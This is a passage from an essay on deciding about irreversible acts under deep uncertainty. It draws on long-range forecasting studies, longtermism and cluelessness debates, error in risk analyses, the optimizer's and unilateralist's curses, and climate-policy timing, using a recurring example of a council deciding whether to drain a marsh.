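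Both formulas are models, and nobody has measured either rate for a whole society. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) describe a long dispute about whether societies behave like the weather. Sceptics think events too small to notice can push history off course. Their opponents think stabilising feedback often brings it back, so some outcomes remain predictable. If a village bakery closes, for instance, another may open because people still want bread.

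Even errors that grow exponentially can't grow forever. As forecasts of July weather in Paris reach further ahead, they soon become no better than the July average, but that average still helps someone pack a suitcase. Similarly, the council might have no idea who will govern the district in a century but still be fairly sure that people there will need clean water.

The washout formula assumes that the yearly chance of cancellation is constant and known. If people are unsure of it, they should expect more of the effect to last than they would calculate from the average chance. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After 500 years, the expected share remaining is about 48%, whereas a calculation using the average of the two rates gives 8%. Most of the 48% comes from the 0.01% case, in which the effect is very durable.

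### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Tetlock and colleagues have some of the best evidence on forecasts that look decades ahead. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Some of the forecasters specialised in the subject, and the others were educated generalists.

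The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last row for each subject shows the score of someone who knew in advance what share of the cases would change, but not which ones.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
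|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: share known | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: share known | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The scores got worse with time, partly because more countries changed over the longer periods, so forecasters had more to get wrong. The comparison with the last row allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score at 25 years was still half that of someone who knew the share of countries that changed. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, forecasters beat the same benchmark by about a third at five years but only about an eighth at 25, and specialists did no better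 than anyone else.

Predictability faded at different speeds in the two subjects, but it had not disappeared in either after 25 years. This is more encouraging than Tetlock's earlier work, which found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards that of random guessing within about five years. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. They also warn that the samples were small and the period fairly calm.

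A good forecasting record can depend on a disaster not having happened. In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for the other forecasters. The specialists scored better only because there was no war, and nobody can rerun the decade to find out which group was closer to the true risk.

Older forecasts are difficult to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, and whether the forecast succeeded depends on the margin allowed and on how hard the question was. Many other forecasts were too vague to check or, as Open Philanthropy notes, concerned quantities that people may have stopped measuring reliably. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*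 cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that found long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

All these studies also test an easier skill than the one the council needs. They measure how well people predict what will happen, while a decision depends on the difference between what will happen if one acts and if one doesn't. Someone could have been sure in 1997 that Pakistan would soon test a bomb without having any idea whether a particular trade agreement would delay it. People see only one of the two futures, so they get little feedback on how well they judge the difference.

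### How long a difference has to last

Tarsney's paper examines a strong form of longtermism, which holds that the distant future should largely determine what people do now. It models two ways of spending a million dollars. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years, and its benefit comes from all the lives lived after that.

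The second option makes only a tiny difference to the risk. Tarsney assumes that if humanity spent all its working time for a thousand years on trying to survive, its chance of survival would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately low estimate.

The money's effect then depends on how long the difference lasts. Tarsney supposes that events that nullify the difference occur at some yearly rate r. Such an event is either a later catastrophe that kills everyone anyway or the appearance of a new civilisation that would have replaced humanity if humanity had died out. After either, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years.

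If people stay on Earth and go on enjoying about 6 billion healthy years of life each year, a difference that lasts 1/r years on average is worth

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / r = 0.00012 / r

healthy years. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one nullifying event in 83 million years. The condition is far easier to meet if people settle other stars, because the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time. In Tarsney's version of that case, the rate only has to be below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years.

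Uncertainty about r then helps the longtermist, for the same reason that an uncertain rate of cancellation left 48% of an effect instead of 8%. Tarsney suggests there is at least a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if it does, at least a one in a thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million a year. These chances alone make reducing the risk worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of that value depends on both being true, which has a probability of one in a million, and also on the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if people are willing to rely on such small probabilities, but isn't sure that they should be.

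In the model, a choice matters in the long run only if both of its possible results last, so being irreversible is not enough. Draining the marsh is permanent, but a refusal to drain it lasts only until a later council gives way. If the chance of that is 1% each year, the refusal lasts about a hundred years on average. Extinction is unusual because both extinction and survival may last a very long time. Tarsney thinks that reforms of institutions or values generally have less lasting effects, since people can undo them or make them later.

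### A billion years

Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Tarsney. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, he argues that people can't justifiably believe that anything they can do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion or more years from now.

Part of the case is a calculation of how likely an action's intended effects are to wash out over time. Suppose someone gives money to reduce the risk of extinction, hoping that a trillion extra people will live good lives in the distant future. A long chain of events has to connect the gift with that result. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is less than one in 10 to the power of a million. Even if the risk of a break is 1% per million years, the chance that it lasts that long is about 0.004%.

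Schwitzgebel also tells stories in which apparently terrible acts help the distant future. In one, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens the survivors into being more careful. If this lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years, humanity's chance of lasting that long rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel, who isn't advocating war, uses such stories to show that they are easy to make up and that people have no good way to tell which are true on a scale of a billion years.

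A third argument again involves the problem of infinite values. If there is even a small chance that the universe lasts for ever, any act may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, which leaves its expected value undefined.

The washout calculation is less decisive than it looks because it assumes a fixed chance of a break. If there is even a one in a thousand chance that civilisation will become almost perfectly stable, the expected share of the effect that survives is closer to one in a thousand than to one in 10 to the power of a million. Schwitzgebel considers this possibility but thinks it is too unlikely to justify planning a billion years ahead. The washout argument does not apply to shorter periods, and he thinks people should attempt modest guesses about the next thousand years.

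### Simple and complex cluelessness

Some philosophers think the power to predict consequences fades much sooner. In 2000, James Lenman argued that people are almost completely ignorant of the consequences of what they do today. A person who stops to help a stranger across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that night, and even a few seconds can change which child. A different child will live a different life and have different descendants.

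MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* lays out an argument against the theory that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. People can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects, so if the theory were true, nobody could tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. People plainly can tell, so the theory must be false. One reply in the notes is that unknown reasons don't weaken known ones, since a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake.

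In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) agrees with Lenman about actual consequences. Changes in who is born spread rather than die away, and people can't rely on good and bad effects to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero. A foreseeable benefit of 1 would therefore barely change the probability that the total is positive.

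For any story in which helping the stranger leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. These possibilities change the expected value of both acts by the same amount, so the person should help because of the benefit they can foresee.

Lenman had objected to this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. The principle can contradict itself. For a book of unknown colour, it seems to give red a probability of one half if the options are red and not red, but one tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unlimited form of the principle. Everyone relies on some version of it when they give heads a probability of one half for a coin they know nothing about, and the stories about the stranger match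 so exactly that it is safe to use in that case.

The difficulty returns when people have real reasons on both sides. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which also affects population size for generations. There are serious arguments both for and against a larger population, and this effect could be larger than the benefit to the children. The arguments aren't symmetrical, so people can't assume that they balance. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and calls cases like helping the stranger simple cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction and holds that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

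Greaves tentatively suggests that people in complex cases should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose draining the marsh brings a foreseeable gain of 10, and the council can only say that the effects on the distant future are worth between −100 and +100 on average, depending on which probabilities it uses. Draining the marsh is then between 90 worse and 110 better than leaving it alone. One rule that Greaves discusses permits an act unless another is better on every probability in the range, so the council may either drain the marsh or leave it alone. A stricter rule permits an act only if no other is better on any of them, which rules out both options, so neither rule favours leaving the marsh alone over draining it.

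### Consequences nobody has thought of

In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness makes cluelessness much more widespread. People who want to do the most good for everyone, whenever they live, have to consider all the consequences of an act, including those that nobody has thought of and those that people can describe only very vaguely. A catch-all column gives such possibilities a single value. DiGiovanni denies that people have grounds for any single value, and thinks they should use a wide range. If that range doesn't settle which of two acts is better, he thinks they should suspend judgement about which does more good overall.

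One reply is that the unknown effects of two acts are equally likely to favour either, so they can be ignored when comparing the acts. This works for the stranger crossing the road but is doubtful for the marsh. The council knows a little about the kinds of change that draining the marsh would set off, such as new settlements and new diseases. This gives it reason to doubt that the effects are evenly balanced, but not enough to tell which choice they favour overall.

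People have often tried to improve things and succeeded, even though they overlooked a great deal. This record is weak evidence about effects over thousands of years, because it mostly covers effects within a lifetime or so and nobody has tracked the longer-term ones.

A more practical answer is that people have to choose anyway, so they may as well act on their best guess. Greaves mentions a similar view, that a rational person settles on some probabilities and follows them. This gives the council an answer, but another council with the same evidence could settle on slightly different probabilities and reach the opposite one. DiGiovanni's conclusion seems right where such small differences can reverse the answer. It is less convincing as a claim about nearly everything, because how wide a range of probabilities people should use is a matter of judgement, and the argument depends heavily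 on choosing a very wide one.

### Why unpredictability alone doesn't favour inaction

None of this is yet a reason to hold back, because the distant future is just as hard to foresee if the council leaves the marsh alone. Different people will meet, and different children will be born, than if it had drained the marsh.

A cautious person might answer that one should judge acts by their worst case. The result then depends on whether the council uses inaction as the starting point. If it does, leaving the marsh alone is treated as certain to be worth 0, and draining it could be 90 worse, so the council should refuse. Suppose the council instead gives each option its own range of distant effects, from −100 to +100. With the foreseeable gain of 10, the worst case for draining is −90, while the worst case for leaving the marsh alone is −100, so the council should drain it.

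Unpredictability therefore supports caution only with the help of some further premise about how irreversible acts differ from others.

One possible reason for caution about irreversible actions is that their effects last while those of other actions fade. This is often true of their direct effects, provided that nobody would have done the same thing later. But lasting effects can be good. The eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, and would have been worth less if it weren't. Persistence raises the stakes of a decision without showing which option is better. It justifies deciding more carefully, because an error that lasts a thousand years does more harm than the same error lasting ten.

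Another possibility is that the effects people fail to predict are mostly harmful. This is plausible when an act disturbs a system that already works well. A random change to a clock is much more likely to stop it than to make it keep better time, and the same may be true of a marsh that has filtered a town's water for centuries. The large construction projects that Flyvbjerg studied also, on average, turned out worse than planned.

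The argument weakens as the effects become more remote. Draining a marsh changes which people exist three centuries later and what they do, and there is no reason to think the people who would otherwise have lived would have been better. Even over 25 years, forecasters' mistakes include both good and bad surprises. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about 6 percentage points on average and underestimated changes to borders by about 3. It was good that nuclear weapons spread less than forecast, but many of the border changes came about through war. The premise best applies to acts that damage something people depend on but only partly understand.

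The most promising premise is that later people can correct course. It doesn't require errors to be mostly harmful. Suppose the unforeseen effects of draining the marsh are equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. If nobody can restore the marsh, they are worth 0 on average. Now suppose that people could flood it again at a cost of 20, and that if the effects were bad they would have an even chance of noticing in time to prevent the harm. Being able to restore it adds

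0.5 × 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 20

because people keep the good surprises and get rid of some of the bad ones. Leaving the marsh alone has a similar advantage, since a later council can still drain it if that turns out to be a good idea.

Growing errors make this advantage larger. Suppose again that errors double every two years from a starting point of 1%. A town that manages its marsh with sluice gates can reassess it and make a new forecast every five years, so it never needs to see further ahead than that, and its error never rises above about 6%. A town that drains the marsh for good has to rely on its first forecast for as long as the effects last, even though that forecast becomes useless after about 11 years.

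The proposed penalty for the cost of reversal reflects this, since a high cost limits what later people can put right. But they also have to recognize that something has gone wrong, which may be hard. If people fall ill within ten years of the draining, doctors may trace the illness to the new water supply, but if the district goes to war after two hundred years, nobody will be able to tell whether draining the marsh contributed. Flooding the land again also wouldn't bring back the history that would have happened without the draining. Later people can therefore correct only a small part of what follows from an act. However, they don't always need to know the cause. A town that keeps flooding can restore its wetlands whatever made the floods worse, as long as it still has the necessary land, plants and birds.

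Correction also depends on people being willing and able to repair the damage. Draining the marsh may have removed their wish to restore it, and a district that has become too poor or too badly governed to run its sluice gates gains little from having them. Sometimes inaction takes the choice away. If the sea is about to break into the marsh and turn it to salt water for good, a council that wants to leave its successors free to decide has to build a wall.

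## Why a convincing argument for a drastic act may be wrong

A case for a drastic act can seem sound and still be wrong, and this is more likely than people tend to think. A council that knows its forecasts are poor has an obvious reason to hesitate before draining a marsh. But if its engineers present a detailed case for draining it and nobody can find a mistake, the members may feel that they have to go ahead, even though the case could still be wrong.

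### Errors in the analysis

Suppose analysts calculate that an act has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. That figure assumes that their reasoning is sound. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. If the analysis has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster is 1% likely if it is, the total is

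0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the chance that the analysts made a mistake. If the act brings a benefit of 1 and the disaster would cost 200,000, the act is worth 0.8 on the analysts' figure and −1.2 on the corrected one.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of doses wrong. The mistake can also be in the model or the theory behind it. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million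 years old was too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

Physicists made a subtler mistake about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. They calculated that it had less than a two in a billion chance per year of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider had been safe even though the original argument was faulty.

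*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, so the real risk depends almost entirely on how likely a disaster is if the argument is wrong.

The chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed is also the hardest part to estimate. If that chance were only one in a million, the total risk would still be one in a million. Critics worried that the method might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. A figure like 1% is therefore justified only if there is some plausible way for the disaster to happen.

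"Probing the Improbable" also considers the possibility that its own method is wrong. In its main example, allowing for error raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who is 90% sure that the method is mistaken should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

A second argument can remove most of the added risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk of disaster falls back to just over one in a million. Two analyses that rely on the same theory can fail together, so the second reduces the risk much less.

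### Choosing the plan that looks best

Suppose the council compares ten plans for the marsh, each with a true value of 0. The engineers' estimates are right on average, with a standard error of 1. Some will be too high and others too low, and the council will choose the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 1.5 on average. It will usually be disappointed, even though the engineers weren't biased towards any plan. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

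The average disappointment is 0.85 with three plans and about 2 with thirty. It is smaller if one plan really is much better than the rest, or if the estimates share the same errors. For instance, a mistake about the price of wheat might raise all ten estimates together without affecting which comes first. For three plans whose true values are 1 apart, Smith and Winkler's paper originally put the average disappointment at 0.22, but they corrected this to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader led them to a mistake in their simulation.

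Drastic plans are especially likely to come first by luck, because people have seldom tried them and their estimates contain larger errors. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before the analysis. In a simple model with normally distributed values and errors, the adjusted estimate is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

where m is the average value of plans of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard error of the estimate. The larger the error, the closer the adjusted estimate is to m. Suppose m is 0 and the council is comparing two plans:

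| | Estimate | Standard error | Adjusted, if τ = 1 | Adjusted, if τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the sluice gates | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Drain the marsh | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

If τ is 1, the adjustment reverses the ranking and the council should repair the gates. The council needs no special rule against drastic acts, because the adjusted estimates already correct for the optimizer's curse. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the curse as a separate reason for caution.

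But the council has to know τ, and if τ is 4 it should drain the marsh after all. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where people are supposed to get such figures. He suggests instead setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the plan whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors before the result fell below that minimum. If the council needs at least 1, the estimate for repairing the gates can be too high by 2 standard errors and the estimate for draining the marsh by only 1.5, so it should repair the gates. If it needs at least 1.5, the margins are 1 and 1.25, so it should drain the marsh. This method avoids guessing τ, but the council's choice now depends on the minimum it sets.

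### When one person can act for everyone

In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England and released them in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea for it to happen.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone wants what is best for all. If each of five people has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

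1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

When several people could each take the same action, the one who acts is the one with the most favourable estimate of its value, and that estimate is probably too high. Someone who finds that everyone else with the same opportunity has declined it should therefore doubt their own judgement. The problem also arises with reversible acts, but then the others can undo the mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the effect. The five could hold a vote. With the same error rates, a majority would wrongly favour acting only about 0.9% of the time. If they can't communicate, each could imagine how a vote would go, or act only if their own estimate is well above zero. In one version of the model, with a standard deviation of 1 for both the true value and the errors, the best threshold for that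 estimate is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

Such agreements can work. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed its safety. They met in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

Voting helps much less if everyone makes the same mistake. If all five rely on one faulty report, there is a 10% chance that they all favour acting, in which case a vote will approve it. The curse can also prevent good acts. If any of five countries can veto a treaty that would benefit everyone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance of a veto is again 41%.

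### Distrusting one's own reasoning

In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), Anna Salamon argues that people often do worse by acting on their theories than by following habit and convention. One of her examples is Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who wrote about how technology affects people and murdered innocent people in support of his ideas. Salamon thinks that his beliefs were no crazier than most people's, but that he was unusually likely to act on them. Most people's theories do less harm because people seldom act on them. For example, someone who feels 99% sure a business will succeed rarely bets their life savings on it.

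These examples don't show how often reasoning does worse than habit, because Salamon chose cases that had gone badly. Some readers also doubted that she had identified the cause. People who die in religious wars may be putting ideals above their own interests without doing an unusual amount of reasoning. Custom has a poor record too, since it helped to keep slavery going for thousands of years. Salamon recommends checking how well each way of deciding has worked before, rather than assuming that tradition is right. She also recommends approaching a question from several angles and building safeguards into plans in case the reasoning is wrong.

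In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky focuses on arguments for harmful means. He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than their leaders, but to use power for their own benefit once they have it. A person may therefore think that cheating to seize power is best for everyone, whether or not it is.

The fact that a drastic act seems best can be weak evidence that it is. Suppose people consider seizing power 1,000 times, and it would really be best in 10 of those cases. It seems best to them in 9 of those 10, but also in 99 of the other 990. So when it seems best, it really is best in only 9 of 108 cases, or about 8%. If it seemed best in only one of the other 990 cases, the figure would be 90%.

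Yudkowsky prefers a fixed rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the group, because anyone correcting for the bias case by case would have to estimate its size with the same biased judgement. He still thinks consequences are what matter, and defends the rule because people who follow it should get better results. He wouldn't apply it to artificial minds that lack the bias. Minds with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the harm they did to others, might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, so they would need the opposite rule.

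Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a broader test in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025). The test is how hard it is to abuse a style of argument to justify something one had already decided to do for other reasons. For example, a council member who would profit from draining the marsh could claim that it will benefit people in a thousand years, and nobody could check. Appeals to unknown dangers also do badly on this test, because people can use them to oppose almost anything. Buterin recommends holding firm principles that override clever arguments and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking.

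### Mistaken arguments for doing nothing

A case for inaction can contain the same errors. Suppose experts tell the villagers below the natural dam that it has a one in a million chance of bursting. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their report is flawed, and a 1% chance of a flood in that case, the villagers' total risk is about eleven in a million. Allowing for error then strengthens the case for draining the lake, which is the irreversible act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is itself an option.

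A general distrust of drastic arguments would also have prevented some acts that many people now admire. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the example of the two urns, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most other people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among everyone with access would have stopped him.

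Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. A vote that included outsiders might also have supported Ellsberg. They accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, because people otherwise deferred too much to authority. If so, their advice would have made things worse, so whether to follow it depends partly on whether people already tend to defer too much or to act alone too readily.

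Irreversible acts still differ in one respect, which is that finding the error afterwards doesn't help. Suppose a reformer has an argument for an act that gains 10 if the argument is sound and loses 20 if it is flawed. There is a 30% chance that it is flawed, and if so, critics have an even chance of discovering this each year. Each year of delay reduces the gain by 1. If the reformer publishes the argument and acts only if it survives a set number of years of criticism, the plan is worth:

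| Years of criticism | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the plan | 1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.15 | 3.83 |

The reformer should therefore wait three years and then go ahead if nobody has found a flaw. By then, the chance that the argument is flawed has fallen to about 5%. Waiting longer would lose more than it gained, so this kind of caution doesn't block a sound reform forever.

Now suppose that the harm would take three years to arrive, and that people could undo the act before then at no cost. Acting at once would be worth

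0.7 × 10 − 0.0375 × 20 = 6.25

which is better than any delay, because critics can look for the flaw just as well after the act as before it. Waiting is also pointless if nobody examines the argument.

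## When waiting is the greater risk

Postponing an irreversible act can also do permanent damage. If the villagers below the natural dam decide to study it for another year and it bursts that spring, it will be too late to drain the lake. People who want to keep their options open therefore have to ask what they lose while they wait, and who will be deciding when the wait is over.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

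Much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries, but a government that replaces its coal plants can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls the unrecoverable spending a sunk cost and the lasting damage that early action avoids a "sunk benefit". The sunk cost is a reason to wait for more information, while the sunk benefit is a reason to act sooner.

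*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the same tension. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. According to Pindyck, Kolstad showed in 1992 that faster learning calls for lower emissions now if the policy has no sunk costs. If part of the cost is sunk, the effect can go either way.

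Suppose a country can replace its coal plants for 30. There is a 30% chance that warming will be severe, in which case replacing them now prevents damage of 100. Otherwise it prevents damage of only 10. Acting now is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 − 30 = 7

If the country waits ten years to find out, it will replace the plants only if warming is severe. By then, the extra emissions will have done damage x that nobody can undo, so waiting is worth

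0.3 × (100 − x − 30) = 21 − 0.3x

Waiting is better if x is below about 47. It is worth 15 when x is 20 and 3 when x is 60.

Pindyck's own model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. In it, the harm done by each unit of pollution changes at random over time, and a government can make one permanent cut in emissions at a cost it can't recover. It should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that would justify the cut in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward or downward trend in the harm, and random changes of about 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until pollution is doing twice as much harm as the ordinary analysis requires.

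That result depends on damage rising in proportion to the amount of pollution. If it does, a tonne emitted during the delay does the same harm whatever happens later, and the ordinary analysis already counts that harm. Delay is more dangerous if extra warming could set off a catastrophe. In simulations that included an avoidable catastrophe and both kinds of irreversibility, the build-up of greenhouse gases affected the best policy more than the sunk investment did.

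Sunstein concludes that environmental policy often involves "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting fossil fuel use, for example, may lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. He still rejects the advice to wait and learn about the climate, because he thinks the lasting losses from warming justify the lasting costs of preventing it. That conclusion depends on judging the size of the losses, and advice to keep options open is no substitute for that judgement.

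### Chances that close

An opportunity may also disappear while people wait. A reformer may need the support of a minister who will soon leave office, for example. In the basic example, where an act has a 60% chance of gaining 20 and a 40% chance of losing 20, acting now is worth 4 and waiting a year for certain news is worth 10. If there is a chance w that the opportunity will be gone by then, waiting is worth

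12(1 − w) − 2

which is more than 4 as long as w is below one half. Waiting for decisive news can therefore be worthwhile even if the chance to act may well be lost. If the news is right only 80% of the time, w has to be below one quarter.

The opportunity often shrinks instead of disappearing. A health service that delays a vaccination campaign can still vaccinate most of the children next year, but not those who have died in the meantime. The harm from waiting depends on how much of the benefit people could still get by doing something similar later.

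Many acts can be partly undone. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, measures reversibility by the share of an act's effects that would be worth reversing, given what else people could do with the same resources. If people in the basic example could undo three quarters of the harm without any other loss, acting now would be worth 12 − 0.4 × 5 = 10, the same as waiting. If they could undo more than that, they should act now, even if the rest were permanent.

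### Delaying a very good future

Delay looks worst to people who give moral weight to everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe. Each year of delay prevents some of those lives. This seems to give utilitarians an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

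Bostrom concludes instead that the priority should be to make it as likely as possible that humanity eventually settles space. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable. A year's delay would lose a billionth of that value, while a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of reaching that future would lose a hundredth. Raising the chance by one point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.

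The case for caution supports waiting only if waiting makes people safer. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until it develops some protective technology, delaying that technology by a century adds a risk of about 9.5%, so safety is a reason to develop it sooner.

The reasoning also changes for someone who cares only about people already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this perspective to superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live but would live for 1,000 if superintelligence arrived safely. If the only alternative were never to develop it, developing it would raise their life expectancy as long as the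 chance of dying in a catastrophe were below 96%.

But people could also wait for the technology to become safer. About 0.75% of people die each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is now 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Under many of the assumptions he tried, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

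In a note to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stressed that he had left out other important considerations, including the effect on humanity's long-term survival. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) objects that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. If the principle forbids any choice that creates a risk of serious harm, the villagers may not leave the lake alone, because the dam might burst, and they may not drain it, because they might run out of water. He thinks people can get an answer from such a principle only by ignoring some of the risks.

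Weaker versions avoid this problem. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage because full scientific certainty is lacking. Few people would object to that, but it leaves open how much precaution to take. Grant and Quiggin avoided paralysis by requiring a secure option. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) instead offers two narrower principles. One is to pay for the option of preventing irreversible harm later, and the other is to take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

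When every option carries some risk of catastrophe, a natural rule is to choose the one that makes it least likely. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that such rules conflict with other requirements of reasonable choice. As Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains, the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems shows that four conditions can't all hold:

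| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Precaution | If two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, prefer the act with the lower chance, provided the difference is large enough. |
| Trade-offs | If a better ordinary outcome becomes less likely and a worse one more likely, some non-negligible fall in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it. |
| Dominance | Never prefer one act to another that does at least as well whatever happens. |
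| Ordering | Rank all acts consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. |

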